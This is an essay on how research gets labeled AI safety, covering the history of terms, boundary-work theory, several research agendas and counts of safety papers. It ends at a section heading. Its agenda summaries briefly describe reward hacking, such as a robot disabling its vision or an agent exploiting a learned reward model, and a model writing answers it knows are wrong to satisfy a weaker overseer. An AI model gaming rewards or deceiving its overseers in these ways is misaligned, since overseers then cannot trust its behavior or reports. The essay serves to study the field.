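# How research gets labeled as AI safety and what the label does

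## The words, the older fields and the idea of boundary-work

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Researchers, companies and governments use the term but disagree about what falls under it. A broad definition covers any work on making AI systems perform as intended without harmful side effects. A narrow definition covers only misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that nobody meant them to have), misuse, loss of human control and catastrophic risk from highly capable systems. Much research fits only the broad definition, and some of it is decades older than the term. Presenting such research as AI safety is relabeling, which means giving existing research a new name, whether or not the work changes.

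Classifications of AI safety research can differ on the same kind of paper. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a systematic review of 383 papers, cites as AI safety research a paper on adversarial examples that Andrew Ilyas and colleagues presented in 2019 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies them. A 2026 analysis on the web forum LessWrong, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted at NeurIPS and two similar conferences. The model sorted each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explainability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified nine of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as AI safety. Nine is too few to include much of that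 year's robustness research, so the model must have put most papers like the one by Ilyas and colleagues in the other classes.

The people counting AI safety research used different definitions of it, and no authority sets a standard one. Staff at the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research trends, looked for an authoritative definition, found none and wrote their own (*How we define AI safety tools*).

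### Three fields that came first

Constrained optimization is the mathematics of maximizing one quantity while keeping others within limits. Joseph-Louis Lagrange worked out a general method for it in the eighteenth century, and mathematicians in the twentieth extended it to upper limits, such as budgets and capacities. AI safety researchers most often use a version called the constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximizes reward while keeping the expected value of another quantity below a limit. Most of the motivating examples in Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook on the subject came from telecommunications networks.

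A method is robust if it keeps working when its assumptions fail. The statistician George Box brought the word into statistics in 1953 to describe tests that give sound answers even on data that violate their assumptions. Control engineers later designed controllers that stay stable when the model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Machine learning researchers began studying deliberate attacks in the early 2000s, when spammers were rewording their messages to get past filters.

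Fairness researchers study whether a decision procedure treats some groups of people worse than others without good reason. In the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, specialists in employment and admissions testing proposed mathematical definitions of an unbiased test, including one by Anne Cleary in 1968. Many computer scientists took up the subject in the 2010s, as lenders, employers and courts began to rely on machine learning models. These computer scientists mostly classified it as AI ethics, the study of harms that AI does to people and groups.

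So none of the three fields needed the term "AI safety" to develop. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take this history as a reason to use the label widely. In their view, research on agents that learn under constraints continues control theory, research on robust classifiers continues reliability engineering, and AI safety as a whole belongs to the long tradition of making technology safe. The same history could also be used to argue that the label is unnecessary, because these fields already had adequate names.

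### How "safety" and "alignment" changed places

The fear that machines might escape human control is much older than either word. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces it to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that machines might come to dominate their makers. *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the fear to a wide public. According to an essay in Quanta Magazine, the book made prominent the view that AI systems must be aligned with human goals and values because a capable machine that misunderstands what people want could threaten humanity's existence.

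David Krueger, a machine learning researcher and a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, gives the fullest account of what happened to the vocabulary next. Krueger has long been part of the community that thinks AI might cause human extinction. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger dates the adoption of "AI safety" to around 2015 and interprets it as an effort to make worries about extinction respectable by grouping them with ordinary engineering problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. People also spoke of "short-term" and "long-term" safety. These terms grouped AI ethics with self-driving cars, although the two fields had almost nothing to do with each other, and implied that extinction was a distant concern.

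Broadening "AI safety" to include people such as car engineers left those worried about extinction without a term of their own. Some started saying "AI existential safety". Others turned to "alignment", which then referred specifically to the problem of stopping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals at odds with those of its creators or of humanity. Krueger wrote in a 2021 doctoral thesis that "alignment" had overtaken "safety" as the popular term and was more specific to existential risk.

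Then "alignment" broadened too. Krueger's sequel, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, puts the turning point at GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next piece of text. Given a list of fruits with their French names, it could supply the next translation, but it did not follow instructions. Developers needed alignment techniques to turn it into something customers could use, and a problem that many AI researchers had dismissed as nonsense very quickly became central to the industry. "Alignment" came to mean getting language models to do what people want. Krueger objects that this differs from getting a model to *want* to do what people want, since a willing model may fail for lack of skill.

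Meanwhile, the word "safety" became associated with extinction risk again. Krueger recently spoke with a researcher who claimed to "just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and says the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

This is one participant's recollection, and Krueger offers the claim about motives in 2015 as a personal view. The 2021 thesis is better evidence, because it records the usage of its time. Some numbers also fit the later part of the story. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, counts preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, and finds 25 in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. It explains the rise by saying that the technique stopped being a safety topic and became standard practice. The count shows only the growth, but if the explanation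 is right, research can lose a safety label as well as gain one, and may lose it just when the research succeeds.

### Boundary-work

Sociologists of science call this kind of activity boundary-work. Philosophers had long looked for the feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the requirement that some possible observation could refute a theory. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, observed that people settle the question every day in practice. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Because careers and money depend on these decisions, Gieryn set aside the question of what science essentially is and studied how scientists describe it when they have something at stake. Gieryn used "boundary-work" for their habit of picking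 out characteristics of science that distinguish it favorably from a rival activity. In wider use, the term covers all the arguments and practices people use to draw, widen or defend the limits of a field.

Gieryn's main case is John Tyndall, who succeeded Michael Faraday at the Royal Institution in London and gave public lectures there when British scientists had few jobs and little money. Two groups stood in his way. One was the clergy, who had authority over education and, with the government's approval, called national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera. Tyndall responded by presenting science as useful, because it improved the nation's material life, and as empirical, because unlike religion it checked its theories against observed facts. He also backed a proposal, never carried out, to test prayer by directing the nation's prayers at a single hospital and comparing death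 rates before and after.

The other group was the engineers and mechanics, who had built the railways and telegraphs and, many Britons thought, had done so without help from science. Describing science as useful and empirical, as in the first argument, would not have worked against them, because the engineers were more useful and just as familiar with facts. So Tyndall now presented science as theoretical and pure. A brewer knew from experience which conditions produced good beer, he argued, but only a scientist could say why. He said that scientists sought knowledge for its own sake while mechanics sought profit, and that demanding practical uses of science was like demanding them of Homer's *Iliad*. The emphasis on purity also supported the case for government funding. William Gladstone, prime minister for much of the period, argued that industrialists who stood to profit from research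 could pay for it, but valuing science as culture gave the government a reason to pay instead.

Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith. Science really is both practical and pure, and tensions like this let speakers choose, from several true descriptions, the one that suits their interests. Public funding for civil science rose to about £2 million a year by 1914, or 3.6 percent of civil spending. Tyndall's campaign seems to have helped, but he died in 1893, and a rise over the following two decades must have had many causes besides lectures.

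Tyndall's aim was expansion, which means claiming authority that another profession holds. Gieryn's paper describes two other aims. The first is monopolization, which later writers usually call expulsion, and it means shutting out rivals who claim to belong to the same field. Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh did this to the phrenologists, who judged character from bumps on the skull. The university refused the phrenologist George Combe a chair, while physiologists later absorbed some of phrenology's ideas without admitting its advocates. The second is protection of autonomy. In 1982, the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific publication for fear of helping the Soviet military. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences answered that university research was basic knowledge and a very small source of the leaks. When arguing for funds, the same panel called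 university research essential to technological progress, which blurred the line it had drawn between basic and applied science.

Gieryn expected to find the same style in disputes between specialties within science, but his 1983 paper includes no such case. *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* (2026) describes something close in AI. It draws on interviews with 37 entrepreneurs, engineers, technologists and investors in New York's AI scene, who distinguished their work from that of "hype-beasts" in San Francisco while profiting from the same grand expectations of the technology.

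Krueger's story fits the theory fairly well. The adoption of "AI safety" around 2015 was a case of expansion, though it worked differently from Tyndall's. People worried about extinction gained standing by blurring the line between themselves and ordinary engineers, much as the 1982 panel blurred its line when asking for money. The researcher who says they do alignment and not "crazy" safety is drawing a contrast similar to Tyndall's. Scholars who survey the field also do boundary-work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for a wide boundary and say that it could bring AI safety more funding and support.

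None of this makes their boundary wrong. Tyndall's descriptions served the interests of scientists and were largely true. Gieryn's theory explains why people draw a line where they do, but it offers no test of whether the line follows a real difference in the work. Gieryn doubted that a final test exists. *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, Gieryn's later book, covers disputes over cold fusion and organic farming and finds no stable criteria that separate science from non-science in every case.

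### Terms that several groups can share

Boundary-work is about contests, but groups that mean different things by a word may also use it to cooperate. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied a natural history museum in Berkeley whose work depended on people with little in common. Joseph Grinnell, the director, wanted data for a theory of evolution. Annie Alexander, the patron, wanted a record of a vanishing wilderness. Amateur collectors liked the expeditions, trappers wanted to be paid, and the university wanted prestige. They could share California, though they mapped it differently. The amateurs' maps showed campsites and trails, and the biologists' maps showed shaded ecological zones, both within the same outline of the state. Star and Griesemer call such a thing a boundary object, which each group can adapt to its own needs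 while all of them still recognize it.

Wang argues that "AI safety" is a boundary object in this sense. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as safety issues, while SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, mainly addressed mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet one document's standards and fail the other's. Yet a presidential order on AI could use the same word to cover civil rights, labor disruption and biosecurity.

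That shows that the word has many meanings, but a boundary object requires more than that. Star (2010), in *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, complained that users of the idea dwell on flexible interpretation and neglect how the work is organized. Stoytcheva's *The American flag in context* recounts Star's example of the American flag, where people's different readings are less interesting than the networks of people whose work meets in it. At the museum, Grinnell organized the work by making collectors record the place and time of every capture in a standard format, which let a biologist use an amateur's specimen. Wang points to no equivalent for AI safety. A shared test or data set would be a stronger candidate for a boundary object than the phrase alone.

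The phrase fits better with what Rip and Voß (2013), in *Umbrella Terms as Mediators in the Governance of emerging Science and Technology*, call an umbrella term, a label that gathers varied research and ties it, as a package, to something that society or government wants. The label catches on when scientists offer a package that policy makers want to fund. Nanotechnology is their clearest case. The 1986 Nobel Prize for the scanning tunnelling microscope was later seen as a highlight in the history of nanotechnology, but neither the press release nor the two physicists' acceptance speech mentioned the field. In the 1990s many of the scientists concerned were still happy to say they did materials science or chemistry. In 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and other countries hurried to match it. Research institutes put the word in their names. Publishers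 had launched 18 journals in the field by 1998, and 165 by 2010.

Two later developments in nanotechnology bear on AI safety. Eric Drexler had made the word exciting with his vision of building things molecule by molecule, but mainstream scientists dismissed that vision as science fiction, and he ended up outside the field. Funders also eventually wanted something in return for their money. A Dutch research consortium had presented its themes as basic research, but its successor had to frame much of its work around energy, water, health and food. The successor was also under political pressure to spend 15 percent of its budget on research related to possible risks.

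### Three things a relabeling can be

In the nanotechnology case, several different events look like the arrival of a new label. An account of relabeling in AI safety needs to distinguish between the same kinds of events.

Sometimes research gets *a new name only*. People came to call the 1986 Nobel work nanotechnology, though the work itself had not changed. Any label that a reviewer attaches to a finished paper is also only a new name, including the label on the 2019 paper by Ilyas and colleagues. The name may still fit. But if a count of safety papers rises because reviewers have widened the category, the increase does not reflect any additional safety research.

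Sometimes researchers have *a new motive for the same method*. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that earlier research on safer learning agents arose mainly from technical and computational problems in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), whereas recent studies explicitly aim to align machines' rewards with human goals. A motive can matter a great deal because it guides what a researcher tries next, but it is easy to fake. The evidence for it is usually in a paper's introduction, which a researcher seeking a grant can rewrite without changing the method.

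Sometimes *the work itself changes*, as when researchers pose a different problem, guard against a different danger, or measure something they did not measure before. The Dutch money for research on risks would have funded work of this kind, to the extent that scientists spent it that way. To find evidence of such a change, a reader can look at a paper's methods and results and ask whether the experiment, the data or the score would have been any different without the word "safety".

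One kind of relabeling can turn into another. Many laboratories first adopted "nanotechnology" as just a new name, and some later had to do different research because funders expected their work to match it. The reverse can also happen, if a field keeps its name while its members return to their earlier problems. The kind of relabeling therefore has to be established separately for each field and period.

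## How research agendas and conference categories group existing problems

A research agenda is a paper that lists the problems its authors want a field to work on. They decide which problems belong together, and by citing earlier work on those problems, they bring that work under a common name. Robustness and learning under constraints became part of AI safety partly this way.

### Five problems from 2016

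*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended harmful behavior that comes from poor design of a machine learning system. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The paper groups accidents by where the design goes wrong.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes two problems that can arise when a designer gives a robot the wrong objective. One is a negative side effect, as when a robot rewarded only for moving a box knocks over a vase in its way. The other is reward hacking, as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess disables its own vision. Economists already knew a version of reward hacking as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Engineers had also seen it in an experiment where an evolutionary algorithm, meant to design a circuit that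 kept time, produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer.

Researchers had done much less work on side effects. Others had rewarded agents for increasing their empowerment, which is the maximum information that an agent's possible actions can carry about its future situation. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing it instead, but they saw that this would not work as it stood. A button that cuts power to a million homes gives an agent only two choices, so it counts for at most one bit of empowerment, however much damage it does.

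Sometimes the designer has the right objective but cannot check it often enough during training. A person might need hours to judge whether an office is really clean, and training requires far too many judgments for that. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" called this problem scalable oversight. It suggested showing the agent its true reward only occasionally and letting it learn which easily checked signals, such as visible dirt, predict that reward. The idea resembles semi-supervised learning, in which only some training examples have labels, and the paper said that progress on it would probably help reinforcement learning whether or not it helped safety. The paper also suggested hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent delegates tasks to other agents, and cited work on it from 1993.

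Learning can also go wrong when the objective is fine. For example, a robot experimenting with ways to mop should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Amodei and colleagues called this problem safe exploration, described it as arguably the most studied of the five, and connected it to existing work in control theory. The remaining problem was distribution shift, in which habits a robot learned on a factory floor may do damage in an office.

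Statisticians already had a standard correction for one kind of distribution shift, in which some inputs become more common and others less so, but each input still calls for the same output. The correction weights each training example *x* by *p\**(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), its probability in the new setting divided by its probability in the old one. It becomes unreliable when the settings differ a lot, and nobody can test its main assumption without knowing the right outputs in the new setting. For methods that assume less, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" draws on econometrics and cites a paper from 1949.

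"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups these five problems together on the grounds that they have general causes, even if some readers might see a broken vase or a robot with its eyes shut as just a particular designer's mistake. Almost any robot should avoid knocking over furniture, for example, so a method that teaches this to one robot might transfer to others. The paper also predicts that the problems will grow as developers use more reinforcement learning, put agents in more complex settings and give them more autonomy.

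*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was also written with its audience in mind. Public discussion of AI accidents had centered on superintelligent machines, and the paper argued that such scenarios were unnecessary and likely to produce vague speculation. Google's announcement of the paper, *Bringing Precision to AI Safety* (2016), likewise called for basing concerns on real machine learning research, and described the five problems as "minor issues today". This fits Krueger's account, in which people worried about extinction gained standing by joining ordinary engineers. But the paper is weak evidence about its authors' motives, because it would read much the same if they had cared mainly about cleaning robots.

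The grouping affected the older fields unequally. Research on safe exploration and distribution shift mostly got a new name, along with advice to try existing methods on deep neural networks. Few people had worked on side effects and reward hacking, and the agenda helped pose those problems. The next year, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented a set of small test environments for side effects, reward gaming, safe exploration and several other problems. Shared tests like these could serve as a boundary object, because a researcher worried about extinction and one who only wants better robots could both run them. However, all eight authors worked at DeepMind, and showing that the tests played this role would require evidence that different groups used them.

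Amodei and colleagues did not include privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency or policy among their five research problems, but they listed them as related problems and called research on them urgent and promising. By security they meant attacks on machine learning systems, which later became one of the field's central subjects.

### Four problems from 2021

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini et al., 2021) revised the list of problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also helped write the 2016 paper.

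The new agenda has four areas. Robustness covers rare events and deliberate attacks. Monitoring covers spotting unusual inputs, finding hidden behavior and getting models to express the right amount of confidence. Alignment covers objectives that are hard to state, hard to pursue or easy to game. Systemic safety means using machine learning to improve the conditions in which people run AI, mainly through better computer security and forecasting.

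Researchers had already studied much of this under other names. Anomaly detection was an active research area, and researchers had been measuring calibration in neural networks for years. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, it should rain on 70 percent of the days for which the model gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Hendrycks and colleagues looked to nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, whose crews run hazardous equipment with few disasters, for lessons for the people who would operate future systems.

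Attacks on models moved the furthest between the two agendas. In 2016, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treated them as a related topic, apart from a remark that they might corrupt a learned reward. In 2021, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" put them under its first heading and gave a reason. If a neural network scores an agent's behavior during training, the agent can gain reward by finding behavior that the network wrongly scores highly, much as an attacker looks for an adversarial example. A defense developed against malware authors might therefore also help keep an agent from cheating.

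That argument gives researchers a new reason to use an existing method. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety," by Hendrycks and colleagues, also calls for changes to the research itself. Most researchers studied attacks that alter an image only slightly. The paper calls for research on attacks that people can see, since someone disguising malware has no reason to keep the changes small, and on attacks that defenders do not know about in advance.

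"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" draws on experience in other industries to argue for starting safety work early. It cites a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which found that engineers make about 75 percent of the most critical safety decisions early in development. It also argues that existing software safety methods will not be enough for neural networks, because engineers cannot read a network's weights as instructions or remove its errors with short patches. It compares this to the earlier shift from electromechanical hardware to software, when hardware safety methods failed to cover the new problems.

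"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses a fairly loose test, including problems that greater capabilities would make worse or that would otherwise become harder within the decade. Forecasting qualifies because leaders who misjudge a crisis can make even a reliable technology dangerous, as happened with nuclear weapons in the Cold War. By that reasoning, almost anything that helps institutions make good decisions could count as safety research. Yet the paper leaves out fairness and privacy, listing them as related subjects that it strongly supports. It gives scope as the reason and does not argue that either subject fails the test.

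The paper ends with a comparison that fits awkwardly with defining a separate field. It says that people ask for bridges, not "safe bridges", because they take safety to be part of what a bridge is. If people came to see machine learning the same way, the safety label would have little use.

### Two agendas from 2025

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It combines earlier agendas, including one from 2021, and notes that their definitions differ. It chooses its own definitions for convenience and does not claim they are better. It covers only technical research that makes AI more trustworthy "rather than merely more powerful", which leaves out policy research.

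The Singapore document follows the stages of safety engineering, in which developers specify what a system should do, build it, check that it meets the specification and monitor it in use. This structure allowed it to include subjects that the 2016 and 2021 agendas had treated briefly or not at all. It includes metrology, the science of measurement, because tests of AI systems often don't measure what they are meant to. It also includes system safety, the study of how a machine interacts with the people and organizations around it, which has a long history in aviation and nuclear power. The document also covers watermarks on AI-generated content and the tracking of specialized chips.

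Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, from the same year, focuses more narrowly on research that might help developers reduce the risk of catastrophes such as mass loss of life or permanent loss of human control. One direction is AI control, which means surrounding a model with safeguards that would work even if the model tried to cause harm. Another is unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge that a model has already picked up. The company's alignment team called its list a tasting menu, so it may have left out topics it thought were important.

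The table shows where each agenda put eight topics.

| Topic | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe exploration | Main problem | No heading | No heading | No heading |
| Distribution shift | Main problem | Under robustness | Under robustness | Mentioned as a weakness of monitors |
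| Objectives that can be gamed | Main problem | Under alignment | Under specification | Under scalable oversight |
| Scalable oversight | Main problem | No heading | Under control | Main heading |
| Attacks on models | Related topic | Under robustness | Under robustness | Main heading |
| Looking inside models | Related topic | Under monitoring | Under verification | Under evaluating alignment |
| Fairness and privacy | Related topics | Related topics | Inequality and privacy among the impacts to study | No heading |
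| Organizations around the model | No heading | Discussed under monitoring | Under risk assessment | No heading |

Attacks on models and the study of models' inner workings were first listed as related topics and later became part of the safety agendas. Fairness also began as a related topic but never got its own heading. A likely explanation is that the writers came to see attacks and hidden behavior as routes to the large-scale dangers they worried about, and did not see discrimination that way, though none of the four documents argues this directly. How well established the subjects were cannot explain the difference, because researchers had been working on all three before 2016.

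The label "scalable oversight" stayed the same while the problem it described changed. In 2016 the main difficulty was the time oversight took. A person could judge whether an office was clean, but did not have time to do so for every training example. Anthropic's version still includes that difficulty, but it centers on AI systems that are more capable than the people checking them. Anthropic compares such a system to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and learns to write answers that get high marks even when the student knows they are wrong. Giving the teacher more time would not fix that. A count of papers on scalable oversight from 2016 onward would therefore combine work on rather different questions.

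An old technique can also enter the field with little change. Anthropic's list includes using anomaly detection to flag strange activity inside a language model, and Anthropic suggests that existing methods may already be good enough. If so, the statistics would stay the same, and only the thing monitored and the danger watched for would be new.

### The community behind the label

An agenda has little effect unless people follow it. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes an epistemic community, a group of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge, that does much to spread the AI safety label. The community grew out of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future.

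Ahmed and colleagues looked at four channels through which the AI safety community spreads its ideas. Web forums and career advice draw in newcomers. Forecasting gives members shared expectations about when powerful AI will arrive. Research papers turn the community's concerns into technical problems, and prize competitions pay outsiders to work on them. Someone who enters through these channels is likely to meet reward hacking, robustness and oversight as parts of one subject. An engineer who learned about safe exploration in a control theory course might never have grouped it with those problems.

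Members of the AI safety community rely heavily on trust and reputation, and a fairly small group has a large influence on policy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) discusses the resulting danger of a monoculture, in which everyone makes the same assumptions. It proposes a code that would require researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of deliberate attempts to break their systems. The code would help outsiders check results but would do less about the choice of problems, since a community can report its experiments openly and still have a narrow idea of what safety includes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk may have lost some of the strengths of universities, along with the drawbacks, by building their own intellectual world.

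*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a 2026 sociology paper, concludes that AI safety is a space between fields, a trading zone in which universities, companies, nonprofits and governments can collaborate. On this account, the label's vagueness is useful rather than a sign of immaturity or deception. The paper examines technical experiments that make speculative risks tangible, for instance by provoking a small version of the feared behavior in a laboratory. It also maps who publishes with whom, and finds that people with mixed credentials connect universities to companies. Its third kind of evidence is job advertisements, in which employers have to describe a safety expert when nobody is quite sure what one is.

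The two descriptions are compatible, since a close-knit community can supply the agendas while people with other interests work on the problems. But both studies draw on deliberately chosen material. Ahmed and colleagues looked where the community is most visible, and the sociology paper uses its own selection of experiments and publications. Neither study can therefore show what share of the research now called AI safety comes from people who hold the community's views.

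### From a list of problems to a form

Conferences make the label more official. According to *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021), AI safety still had no conference of its own, but workshops and panels on it had become a regular part of three large AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. A safety workshop gives researchers a reason to call their work safety research, because that is what the organizers ask for.

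Large conferences also ask authors to choose a subject area when they submit a paper, which helps the organizers find suitable reviewers. For a paper about a robot that learns without leaving a safe region, an author might reasonably choose robotics, reinforcement learning or safety if the menu offers all three. The choice doesn't change the experiment, but once it is in a database it looks like a fact about the research, and anyone who later counts papers by category relies on it.

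Some authors have filled in a much longer form, the "X-Risk Sheet". It is based on a framework that Hendrycks and his colleague Mantas Mazeika proposed in 2022 for analyzing how a piece of research reduces existential risk from AI. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) includes a completed sheet as an appendix. The questions include how the work is meant to reduce existential risk, and in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life. The paper's answer is that automated forecasts could improve decisions in legislatures, regulatory agencies and companies, which would lower the risk of conflict and so reduce the pressure to turn AI into weapons.

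Unlike a box to tick, the sheet requires authors to state the steps between their experiment and the danger, so a reader can disagree with a particular step. The sheet includes a warning that individual answers do not settle whether a paper is relevant. But the steps can be very long. An economist who had built a better forecasting model and never heard of AI safety could copy most of these answers without changing the model, so the sheet records only a motive.

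### Accidents that the 2016 agenda passed over

The 2016 agenda was meant to describe concrete problems, but its main example was an imaginary robot. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of its problems with incidents involving real systems. They cite nothing later than 2020, so their criticism does not cover the later agendas.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. The case resembles the "absent supervisor" problem that Leike and colleagues included in their test environments. But Uber's managers did have a way to review operators' behavior. They rarely used it, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

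A Tesla driving on Autopilot had a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, the month before the agenda appeared. The car failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over, so the car had what researchers call safe interruptibility, but the driver had come to rely on the automation and did nothing. Raji and Dobbe argue that in both cases a safety feature existed and worked, and people failed to use it.

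Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. The contest exposed subscribers' private records, and some of them sued. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had described side effects as things a designer overlooks. Raji and Dobbe reply that a company may know about a harm and accept it because other people will bear it. They add harms that occur before a model makes any decision, such as the use of millions of people's faces to build facial recognition, or low pay for workers who label disturbing images.

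Raji and Dobbe chose IBM's Watson as their example for scalable oversight. A cancer center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws kept patient records out of reach, so the system relied on published studies and official guidelines, and its advice was often too general to help. Raji and Dobbe also say the project ended partly because Watson failed to adapt to a new cancer drug. That claim does not hold up, because they date the drug's breakthrough to 2018 and their own source for the shutdown appeared in 2017. The more general point, that a system trained on a substitute for the real task may do badly at the real task, does not depend on the claim about the drug.

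They conclude from these cases that researchers should derive safety problems from real accidents, pay attention to mistakes in building and maintaining systems, and let the people affected help decide what counts as safe.

The best reply is that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) was meant to give machine learning researchers problems to work on. It said that a method for avoiding side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful design. It also acknowledged the engineers who had formally verified the US aircraft collision avoidance system, and explained that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave fuller reasons why older methods would not carry over. A list built only from past accidents would also miss dangers from systems that nobody has built yet. Better technology might have helped in some of these cases. If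 the Tesla had been able to recognize that it could not interpret the scene, it might have warned the driver, and "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021) proposes research on that ability.

This reply is convincing about the car's perception but not about Uber's managers. There is no reason to think established ways of supervising test drivers have stopped working just because engineers cannot verify a neural network line by line. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves used an organizational failure to argue for technical research. They described how Boeing, facing pressure from competitors, took shortcuts on the 737 MAX and leaned on inspectors, and how 346 people then died in two crashes. A researcher could draw the same lesson from that story that Raji and Dobbe draw from Uber's.

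The Singapore document partly addresses the objection. Its section on system safety covers human error, insider threats and whether a company has a procedure for telling senior managers when a model behaves alarmingly. Aviation and nuclear engineers have studied such questions for decades, but the 2016 list left out this part of safety engineering.

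## How papers are counted as safety research

A claim such as "safety makes up 2 percent of AI research" comes from counting papers. The people counting first choose a corpus, the collection of papers to search, and write a definition of safety research. Reading tens of thousands of papers would take too long, so they then sort the papers with keywords or a classifier, a program that assigns each paper to a category. Finally, they validate the results by comparing a sample with the judgment of people or a second program.

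At least five groups have counted AI safety research. They chose differently at every step, and their results are hard to reconcile.

### Five counts

The largest corpus belongs to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). According to ETO's *Documentation*, its database holds more than 280 million scholarly articles, and a classifier picks out those about AI safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 English-language safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2 percent of AI research. The output of safety articles grew by 312 percent over the period.

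ETO uses a broad definition that includes work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias. Bias counts because ETO assumes, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that nobody intends a system to do something illegal or widely condemned. Under that assumption, a credit-scoring program that illegally discriminates by race has failed at its intended function. The definition ordinarily excludes most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, arguments about what fairness is, and research agendas, so the 2016 agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would probably not count.

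Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) defined the field even more broadly in *AI safety*, treating AI ethics and AI policy as branches of it. They searched three academic indexes for papers published from 1985 to 2019 and found that the number rose markedly after 2015. Research on interpretable and explainable AI contributed most to the growth.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh designed their review to find out which risks safety researchers address, not to measure the field's size. In November 2023 they searched two indexes for papers on AI or machine learning with a word beginning with *safe*, *robust* or *align* in the title, abstract or keywords. The search found 2,666 papers, and following citations from 11 influential papers added another 117. They kept 383 after dropping papers that were not mainly about AI, did not include a clear need for safe AI in their stated motivation, or applied only to one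 specialized use.

Two recent counts use a narrow definition. One, a 2026 analysis of three machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR), classifies 2,328 of 55,794 accepted papers as safety research. The number rose from nine in 2019, or 0.3 percent of that year's papers, to 999 in 2026, or 8.3 percent. The 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including several on language processing and three on ethics, to find out whether safety research deals with racial harm. They chose the narrow definition of safety because it determines which risks trigger action under AI companies' safety frameworks. The number of safety papers in their corpus rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025.

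| Count | Papers searched | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Broad | About 45,000 articles, about 2% of AI research |
| Juric and colleagues | Three academic indexes, 1985–2019 | Broad, with ethics and policy | Marked growth after 2015 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Two academic indexes, up to November 2023 | Broad, if the paper states a safety motive | 383 papers kept out of 2,783 |
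| Conference tracker | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Narrow | From 9 papers (0.3%) to 999 (8.3%) |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Narrow | From 34 papers (0.5%) to 1,282 (6.4%) |

### What keywords and classifiers do to a definition

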